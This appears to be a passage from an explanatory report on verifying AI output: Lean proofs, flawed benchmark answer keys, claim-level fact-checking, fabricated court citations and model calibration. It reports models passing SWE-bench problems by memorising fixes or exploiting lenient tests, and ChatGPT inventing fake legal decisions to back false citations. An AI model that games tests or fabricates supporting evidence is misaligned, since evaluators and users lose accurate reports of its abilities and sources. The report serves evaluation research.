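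OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The blogger thezvi adds in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three came from a group without Lean proofs, where one would expect such a mistake to go unnoticed. By 10 October, 14 other papers had needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, consider normal for research at this level. The withdrawn and repaired papers make up 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, but this is not an error rate, because mathematicians had had only four days to read hundreds of papers.

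Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to decide whether that statement expresses the original problem. This is easy to get wrong. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 minus 5 is 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. A careless translation could therefore make a different claim from the original, and Lean would accept a valid proof of it. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. They also note that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%, so a reader can't assume that a Lean proof covers a whole famous problem.

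Even when a formal statement is correct and its formal proof is valid, the proof in the accompanying paper can be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, that product is −1, but the expression is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof that Lean accepted.

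Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the solution OpenAI published in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four additional derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker than the lemma. The researchers traced this difference through the code. ChatGPT also pointed it out when they asked it to compare the two, but that is weak evidence on its own because their question had named the lemma and said they suspected a mistranslation.

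Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch still matters to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma in other work, because the Lean code doesn't support the lemma as the paper states it.

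The same researchers also prove that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics. They show that the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which is itself impossible in general. This result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a mathematician from comparing one paper with its Lean code, although for a long paper that may take as much work as refereeing it.

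### When the answer key is wrong

Reference answers for generated output can be wrong, just like the labels in ImageNet. SWE-bench Verified was for some time a standard test of how well language models write software. It has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. In each, the model receives a report of a bug or missing feature and has to change the code. The change is accepted if it passes hidden unit tests, which mostly come from the project developers' own fix.

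For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company examined 138 of the problems, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that the task didn't mention. In one case, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation". The description never used this name, so a correct solution with a different name for the function failed.
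- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the model had not been asked to add. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI had picked out problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole collection. But the 82 faulty problems alone are 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

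GPT-5.2 passed 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and all three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or descriptions from memory. A model that saw the answer in training can therefore pass a faulty test that rejects correct solutions.

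OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after the audit that flagged 286 problems. Of the collection's 731 public problems, the agent review found 27.4% broken and the engineers found 34.1% broken. OpenAI's own estimate was about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, estimated that 15–24% of the problems are unsolvable. This figure is expected to be lower because problems with lenient tests are broken but easy to pass.

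The best models passed 80.3% of the public problems. If 30% of those problems are broken, at least 10% must be both broken and passed. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that passed only because the tests were lenient, and others may come from models that guessed or remembered what the tests required. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was poorly suited to finding lenient tests, because it examined only problems that a model had often failed.

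Mathematics problems with a single exact answer can also contain errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, and that people would check the flags. In the corrected version, released on 12 June, Epoch AI had fixed 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%). Some of the errors may have been in the questions, so the share of wrong reference answers may be lower. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted all the problems, but a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve, so having a second person check every answer is expensive. An AI-assisted review is much cheaper, but it is likely to overlook a mistake that the model and the answer key share.

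## Checking a long answer claim by claim

A long answer such as the biography of Maria Lund rarely has a reference answer, and it can mix true statements with false ones. Checkers therefore usually split it into atomic claims and look for evidence on each one.

### The procedure

Suppose a model writes: "Maria Lund was a Norwegian chemist. She took her doctorate at Oslo in 1931 and later taught at Uppsala, which awarded her its gold medal." A checker, who may be a person or a program, works through five steps:

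1. Split the text into atomic claims. These two sentences contain at least six: Lund was Norwegian, she was a chemist, she took a doctorate at Oslo, she took it in 1931, she taught at Uppsala, and Uppsala awarded her its gold medal.
2. Rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it alone. "She took it in 1931" becomes "Maria Lund took her doctorate in 1931", because a search for the original wording would find nothing useful.
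3. Retrieve evidence, for example from an encyclopedia, a search engine or a document that the user supplied.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims. If the checker finds support for everything except the medal, the score is 5/6, or 83%.

Many sentences are only partly right, so it helps to check each claim separately, even though judging whole sentences would be simpler. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 pieces of information in each sentence that ChatGPT wrote. About 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

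### From FActScore to current pipelines

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes claim-by-claim checking as the standard way to evaluate open-ended text. The methods FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) established it.

For FActScore, Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Human annotators split the texts into claims, and other annotators compared each claim with the English Wikipedia. Two people labelled each claim in a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 88% to 96% of those claims, depending on the system.

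| System | Requests answered | Claims per biography | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI (with web search) | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

These systems are long out of date, but their scores show how much the counting rules matter. PerplexityAI often copied irrelevant search results into its biographies, and those statements lowered its score. Without them, Wikipedia would support about 85% of PerplexityAI's claims. The average also leaves out requests that a system declined, which probably helped ChatGPT. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people it wrote about became more obscure.

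The method assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they meet these assumptions fairly well. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps the same assumptions.

Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so the researchers also had language models judge the claims. When ChatGPT judged its own biographies without any evidence, it accepted too many claims, giving an estimated score of 90%, compared with 58% from the human annotators. When it was given passages from Wikipedia, its estimate was 65%. A smaller model, combined with a second check based on word probabilities, gave an estimate of 59%.

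ChatGPT was nevertheless better at judging individual claims. Most of its mistakes were accepting false claims, which pushed the average up, while the smaller model's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections roughly cancelled out. A coin toss, which accepts half of all claims, came within 8 points of InstructGPT's score. A program can therefore estimate a system's average well and still be poor at finding the false claims in one biography.

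SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, uses Google where FActScore used Wikipedia. According to Fan and colleagues, a language model writes a search query for each claim, reads the results and searches again, for five rounds. The model then decides whether the results support the claim. By using Google, SAFE can check claims on almost any subject, and *HalluLens* (2025) notes that a search engine also provides more current evidence than a fixed answer key.

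The choice between Google and Wikipedia may matter little for well-known topics. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia to save money, and its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims.

SAFE's more serious weakness with obscure or technical claims is that it uses only the short extracts on the results page. It can therefore reject a true claim whose evidence is in a footnote, or accept a false one because an ambiguous extract seems to confirm it. Fan and colleagues' program instead opens the web pages and PDF files and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It also determines when it has enough evidence, within a limit of five searches.

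To test it, two postgraduate students spent around ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often the programs agreed with the students' joint verdict on whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim.

| Comparison | Source exists | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
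| Fan and colleagues' program | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| A model with OpenAI's web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Because there were so few claims, each program's figure for support has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points, so the programs' ranking is uncertain. But all three were better at establishing that a source exists than at judging what it supports. The students disagreed mainly about how strict to be. One wanted the source to use the claim's specific terms, and the other accepted the same idea in different words.

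Splitting the text caused less trouble. The program extracted 128 claims, only one of which it should have left out. It also found seven valid claims that one or both students had missed.

In another test, a person reviewed 100 of the program's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% of them on existence and 86% on support. The reviewer was asked whether the program's verdict was right, which may have made agreement more likely than if they had judged the claims independently.

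### From single claims to the whole text

A high score for single claims can make a long text seem more reliable than it is. Suppose a biography has 20 claims, each with a probability of 0.97 of being right. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one claim makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the probability that the whole text is free of error is

0.97²⁰ = 0.54.

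If errors are independent, about 544 of 1,000 such biographies are free of error, and nearly half contain at least one. That split depends on how the errors are distributed, even though about 600 of the 20,000 claims are wrong in every case. At one extreme, no biography has more than one error, so 600 are faulty and 400 are free of error. At the other, every faulty biography is wrong in all 20 claims, so 30 are faulty and 970 are free of error.

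Errors in real texts probably cluster, because one mistake can lead to others. Suppose that in 2% of biographies the model confuses the subject with someone of the same name and gets 15 of the 20 claims wrong, while the other biographies have only independent errors. If 97% of all claims are still right, 72% of the biographies have no errors. Half of the wrong claims are in the 2% with confused identities, so a checker who finds one false claim has good reason to check the rest of that text more carefully.

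Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones. They suggested that earlier errors carried over, but also that biographies tend to begin with facts such as nationality, which are common in training data. Fan and colleagues found more direct evidence of errors carrying over in conversations, where 20% of the incorrect references in GPT-5.2's first answers reappeared in its later answers, compared with 4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

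### Claims that mislead together

Suppose a biography of Lund states that she left her institute in May 1938 and that auditors found money missing there in June. If both claims are true and have good sources, the text scores 100%. But a reader will probably suspect Lund of taking the money, even if she left because of an illness that the biography doesn't mention.

Fan and colleagues' instructions forbid the extractor to infer anything that is not explicit, so it should not list "Lund took the money", which the text implies but never states. This rule prevents the program from counting errors against a model for claims that are not in its text, but a person then has to read the whole text to check what the sentences imply together.

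The score also depends on how the extractor splits the text into claims. If 19 of 20 claims are right and the gold medal is invented, the score is 95%. If the extractor splits the medal claim into three (that Lund won a medal, that it was gold, and that Uppsala awarded it), the score for the same text drops to 19/22, or 86%. Since every claim has equal weight, a wrong middle name also lowers the score as much as a false accusation of theft.

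### Omissions

Leaving out something important doesn't lower a text's score, because an omission is not a claim. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. It stated that she became queen and that she had been excluded from the line of succession after her father annulled his marriage to her mother, but it didn't explain how she had returned to the line of succession. A reader would want that explanation far more than most details.

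Texts can also get similar scores even when one covers much more than another. In the same study, Vicuna and Alpaca language models of the same size had almost equal scores, but Vicuna's biographies contained about 51 claims each and Alpaca's about 17. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of refusals along with the score.

The SAFE paper uses a measure called F1@K, which gives credit for length up to a point. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, the number of claims readers are assumed to want, with a maximum of 1. If K is 30, a text with 15 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1@K of 0.67. A text with 40 claims, 32 of them supported, has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1@K of 0.89.

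The longer text scores better here even though it has eight unsupported claims, and a user who needs every sentence to be right may prefer the shorter one. F1@K also doesn't account for which facts are missing. A biography of Mary I could reach K supported facts with details about her clothes without explaining how she came to the throne.

### Opinions, forecasts and missing evidence

Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that 5 were subjective. One stated as fact that an actor's achievements would surely prove heroic. The system had copied this from Wikipedia, where it was a quotation from a *Guardian* journalist.

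When a claim names who holds an opinion, a checker can verify that the person expressed it, even if the opinion itself can't be verified. For example, a checker can use an encyclopedia to settle whether the journalist wrote that the achievements were heroic, but not whether they were. The same is true of forecasts. In 2026, a checker can find out whether a company's chief executive predicted that sales would double by 2030, though nobody can yet look up whether they will. Opinions and forecasts that aren't attributed to anyone need a separate label, because counting them as false would be misleading.

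Another 7 of the 30 claims had no support on the relevant Wikipedia page. One was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Neither her page nor the film's mentioned the other, which is fairly strong evidence against the claim. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity. His page didn't mention any donations, but people often give to charity without anyone adding it to Wikipedia.

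Checkers can also miss evidence. In 3 of the 30 cases, the annotators chose the wrong label, typically because the information was not on the person's own page. For example, Wikipedia mentions Zamfir Arbore's work for the newspaper *Românul* on the newspaper's page but not on his.

For these reasons, it is better to separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims for which there is no evidence. Suppose a checker finds support for 14 of 20 claims, a contradiction for 1 and nothing for the other 5. If the evidence is reliable, between 5% and 30% of the claims are false, but a reader who sees only a score of 70% might assume the figure is 30%.

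In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) avoided this problem by asking 29 models about his own life, so he could judge claims that no public source covers. He found that the best language models could identify errors in such answers with an F1 score of 0.93. But the test covered only one person's biography, and few checkers know their subject so well.

### Support and truth

All these methods measure whether a source supports a claim. Min and colleagues chose this approach deliberately, arguing that sources can conflict and so truthfulness should depend on one the user considers reliable. A FActScore of 90% therefore means that Wikipedia supports 90% of the claims, and some of the supported claims may still be false.

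Wikipedia was wrong about one of the 30 claims. PerplexityAI had written that Sajid Nadiadwala, the producer of *Kick*, won several debut director awards for the film. His Wikipedia page listed one award in a table, but its text mentioned several and cited a news article that didn't support this. The annotators saw both passages and marked the claim as unsupported. A program that retrieved only the incorrect sentence would have accepted the claim.

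A second source helps only if it is independent. If a news site copies its account of the awards from Wikipedia, it also copies any errors, so comparing the two won't reveal them.

A claim may reuse the words of a correct source without being supported by it. PerplexityAI wrote that William Waldegrave's grandfather was King James II. Wikipedia contained the words "whose grandfather was James II and VII", but they described an earlier Waldegrave, the first holder of the title that William's father later held. A program that mainly compares wording could easily accept the claim.

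A checker can verify a summary using only the original text. Checking whether a claim about the world is true requires several independent sources and some judgement about which are reliable. *HalluLens* instead tests whether a model departs from its training data, so it needs a fixed reference rather than a search engine, whose results change.

### HalluHard

HalluHard is a set of 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the model answers, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The instructions require the model to cite a source for its factual claims.

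Fan and colleagues' program then checks up to five claims from each answer. It looks for the cited source, compares details such as the year and page numbers, and checks whether the source's text supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if either the reference or the content fails its check. One model claimed that SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge, and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, but SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time.

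Programming answers rarely cite sources, so a model with web search checks whether the software packages and functions they mention exist. If any of them doesn't, the whole answer counts as a hallucination. The table shows the share of claims that failed in each of the first three fields, the share of answers that failed in programming, and the average across all four fields.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search |
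|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

These models date from late 2025. Web search halved the average for Claude Opus 4.5, but almost a third of its cited claims in the first three fields still lacked proper support. The rate rose slightly with search for Claude on programming (3.3 points) and for GPT-5.2 on legal cases (2.1 points), but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

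The 60% does not mean that 60% of what Claude wrote was false. A true claim fails if the model cites the wrong paper for it, and the program once rejected a real article because the citation gave its last page as 644 instead of 645. The program also skips claims without a citation, so the test doesn't measure how many of those were right.

The questions were also chosen to be hard. Half of the research questions, for example, come from papers with 5 to 30 citations. Fan and colleagues report that models in the GPT-5 family can hallucinate at a rate of about 1% without web search on LongFact, the question set that the SAFE researchers used. GPT-5 Thinking had a rate of 64.8% on HalluHard. The gap reflects the obscurity of the subjects and the demand for exact citations, so neither figure is a general error rate for the model.

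For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also reported failures of reference and content separately.

| Model | Reference fails | Content unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search reduced reference failures by about four fifths for both Claude and GPT-5.2. Unsupported content fell by about two thirds for Claude and less than a third for GPT-5.2. In percentage points, unsupported content fell at least as much as reference failures, but only because it was more common without search.

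The two columns overlap because the program counts the content as unsupported whenever the reference fails. Among claims with a sound reference, the share that the source didn't support fell with search from about 74% to 24% for Claude, and from 64% to 48% for GPT-5.2.

Fan and colleagues say this is because many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A model may then find the right title but have to guess what the paper contains. The researchers think this may explain the difference between Claude and GPT-5.2, since Claude cited encyclopedias more often and GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often.

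A citation is therefore weak evidence that a claim is right. In 2023, Min and colleagues found that 36.0% of PerplexityAI's supported sentences had citations, as did 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

### Fabricated citations in court filings

Checking whether a source exists is especially easy in law. A citation such as "347 U.S. 483" gives the volume and page where a decision begins, and many American decisions are in free online databases. Yet lawyers and litigants keep submitting citations to decisions that don't exist.

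The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline in New York. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such cases, reports that the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six non-existent decisions. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had written those too. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, more for failing to check and correct the error than for making it.

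The copies show why evidence must come from outside the model. When asked for the text of a decision, ChatGPT produced a document that appeared to support the citation, but a search of the court's own records would have found nothing.

Charlotin's database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. The legal software vendor Vaquill reports that it had reached 2,184 by 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. The list grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and has grown by about five a day since.

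These numbers don't measure how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so false citations that nobody noticed are missing. Some of the growth may also come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully.

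Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the database for Stanford Law School, found that most of the American cases involved people representing themselves (quoted on Willison's weblog, October 2025). These litigants may not know that a chatbot can invent a decision, or where to look one up. Lawyers do not have that excuse, although those in *Mata* did blame their limited research subscription.

Some courts now explicitly require this check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court rule change requiring filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". It also cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialised legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering.

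Looking up a citation shows only whether the decision exists. Fabricated citations are the most frequent error in the court cases up to December 2025, according to the website Social Science Space, but false quotations and misrepresented precedents are also common. To find those, somebody has to read the decision and compare it with the filing, which takes much longer.

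## What a language model's confidence measures

Looking up every claim in a long answer takes time, so it would help to know which claims are most likely to be wrong. The document sorter's confidence score identifies the pages it is most likely to have sorted wrongly. A language model also computes a probability for everything it writes, but this is the probability of the words, so a false sentence can have a higher probability than a true one.

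### The probability of a wording

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It is Paris" (0.2), "Paris, France" (0.1) or "Lyon" (0.2). It names Paris 80% of the time, but no single wording has a probability above 0.5. With more ways to phrase the same answer, the 80% would be split into smaller shares. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason not to expect calibrated probabilities for free text.

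Length also affects the probability of a text, which is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose a ten-token sentence says that Maria Lund studied in Bergen, and "Bergen" has a probability of 0.31 while each of the other nine tokens has 0.95. The sentence has a probability of 0.95⁹ × 0.31, or about 0.20. A twenty-token sentence that makes the same claim, with "Bergen" still at 0.31 and the other 19 tokens at 0.95, has a probability of about 0.12.

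Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the n-th root of their product for n tokens. That gives 0.85 for the short sentence and 0.90 for the long one. The long sentence now scores higher only because it has more easily predicted words, and both figures are far above the 0.31 for the word that names the city. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

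Even the 0.31 depends on the preceding text. If the biography has already wrongly stated that Lund grew up in Bergen, the probability of "Bergen" as her university may well rise. If a user asks for a popular myth about the Great Wall of China, a good model gives a high probability to the sentence that astronauts can see it from the Moon.

Most of these problems disappear when the model only has to choose a letter. Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave their models questions with lettered options and recorded the probability the models gave each letter. Each answer is then a single token with no paraphrases, so the model works like a classifier. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of these tests. It did worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which it chose too rarely.

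Lettered options don't guarantee calibration, though. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both now old, on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Of the answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues used the same idea to check free text:

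1. The model answers a question in its own words.
2. A program shows it the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The program reads off the probability of "(A)" as the next token. The researchers call this P(True).

"Oslo" and "She studied in Oslo" now lead to the same two options, so the number of possible paraphrases no longer lowers the score.

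The tests covered trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, short programs, and guessing the last word of a passage. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. It improved when the prompt contained twenty other answers with the right verdicts. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for programs and long mathematical solutions. With these aids, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size.

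Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size had more trouble telling right from wrong among their own answers than among those of smaller models. A model often rates its own wrong answers as plausible. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged the biographies it had written far too favourably when it had no Wikipedia passages to compare them with.

The same researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each training question, so a question with 20 right answers had a target of 0.67. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage. Training on several tasks, including the last-word task, raised the last-word score to 0.85. Anyone using such a predictor in a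 new field therefore has to test it there first.

A model can also be likely to answer correctly without having the relevant knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers in that range at random will be right about three quarters of the time.

### Asking for a percentage

Many companies don't let users see token probabilities. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) could not use them for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anyone can still ask a chatbot to give its confidence as a percentage. But the model generates the reply "95%" token by token like any other text, and nothing forces that number to match how often the model is right.

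The best-known measurements come from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions in subjects from mathematics to classics. Each model had to give an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the test's contributors, reports the models' root mean square calibration error. Like the ECE, this compares confidence with accuracy in each bin, but it squares the gaps, averages them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The classifier with an ECE of 0.038 would have a root mean square calibration error of 0.041.

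| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% |

GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89%, which is possible only if its stated confidence averaged more than 75%. GPT-5 had a lower calibration error. Its higher accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 and still had a calibration error of 72%.

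These errors arise partly because the organisers rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, which is perfect calibration. If the organisers keep only the 100 it got wrong, its accuracy on those is zero and its calibration error is 90%. The last three models in the table came out after the test, so the organisers can't have used them to filter the questions, but these models probably find many of the same questions hard. The figures show how badly stated confidence can fail on very hard questions, but they would be misleading as estimates for everyday ones.

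Zong and colleagues used a less extreme test, PopQA, which has many questions on obscure subjects. GPT-5 mini got about 53% of the questions wrong, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.17. Its confidence still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Among the 56% of answers with the highest confidence, the error rate was 32%.

The wording of the prompt also affects calibration. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell to 0.10 with a prompt that set a score of one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for "I don't know", and that included some principles about honesty and evidence. On Llama 3, whose token probabilities anyone can read, those probabilities were better calibrated than the stated confidence.

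Labelled examples can correct a model's stated confidence, just as they can correct a classifier's scores. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested this on models that rated texts. When GPT-5 nano rated edited headlines for humour, its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.270. Platt scaling, a correction with two adjustable numbers, reduced the ECE to 0.008 after being fitted on 1,000 labelled examples.

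The Brier score improved much less, from 0.320 to 0.233. A constant confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25, so the corrected confidences, though better calibrated, did little to distinguish wrong ratings from correct ones.

Temperature scaling worked less well than Platt scaling. When GPT-5 mini rated how much control the writer of a text seemed to feel, its ECE was 0.624. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.351, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.005. Temperature scaling probably did worse because it can't lower a confidence below 0.5, and the model was right much less than half the time.

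### Comparing repeated answers

A user can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Researchers at Washington State University gave ChatGPT more than 700 scientific claims and asked it ten times whether each was true. According to HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026), ChatGPT was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For several claims it answered "true" five times and "false" five times, an inconsistency that asking once would not have revealed.

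Counting is easy when the only answers are "true" and "false". For free text, somebody has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues developed a method for this, called semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to one question differ in meaning:

1. The model answers the question several times, with a new random draw each time. The researchers used ten answers.
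2. Another language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "It is Paris" do.
3. A program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. It computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how widely a probability is spread.

If P(c) is the probability of group c, the formula is

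semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

The result is zero if all the answers have the same meaning, and it rises as the probability spreads over more meanings. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. For the question about the capital of France, the entropy over the four wordings is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.22 nats.

Three of the wordings mean Paris, so the entropy over meanings is

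−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50 nats.

The biography of Maria Lund shows why grouping answers by meaning matters. The model's probabilities for her university were 0.46 for Oslo, 0.31 for Bergen and 0.08 for Copenhagen. If the remaining 0.15 all went to one other city, the entropy would be 1.21 nats. This nearly equals the entropy over wordings in the Paris example, although the model names Paris 80% of the time and Oslo only 46% of the time. When answers are grouped by meaning, the entropy is 0.50 nats for the Paris example and 1.21 nats for Lund's university.

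When a company hides the token probabilities, the program can use the share of answers in each group instead. If eight of ten answers mean Paris, the entropy is again 0.50. With so few answers, chance can noticeably change this estimate. A model that names Paris 80% of the time will name it in all ten answers about 11% of the time, which gives an entropy of zero.

### How well semantic entropy works

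Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions that covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and simple mathematics. For each question, they generated one more answer at a low temperature, which favours the most likely tokens, and compared it with a reference answer. They then measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones.

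| Score | Average AUROC over 30 combinations of model and question set |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings, corrected for length | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.687 |

A right answer had lower semantic entropy than a wrong one in about 79 of 100 pairs. Semantic entropy is therefore useful for deciding which answers to check first, but many wrong answers also have low entropy. Its advantage over P(True) may also be smaller for newer models, because P(True) seemed to improve with model size.

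Biographies need extra steps because a model that writes the next sentence several times may describe the person's family once and their career the next time, without either fact being wrong. The researchers therefore had a program split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the program compared those answers with the original claim. Each claim's score was the average entropy over its questions. This score separated true claims from false ones better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. When the researchers discarded more than the worst-scoring 20% of claims, however, the claims left after using P(True) were slightly more accurate.

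The grouping step can go wrong. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these answers in separate groups, so the entropy was high even though they didn't contradict each other and the exact day probably didn't matter.

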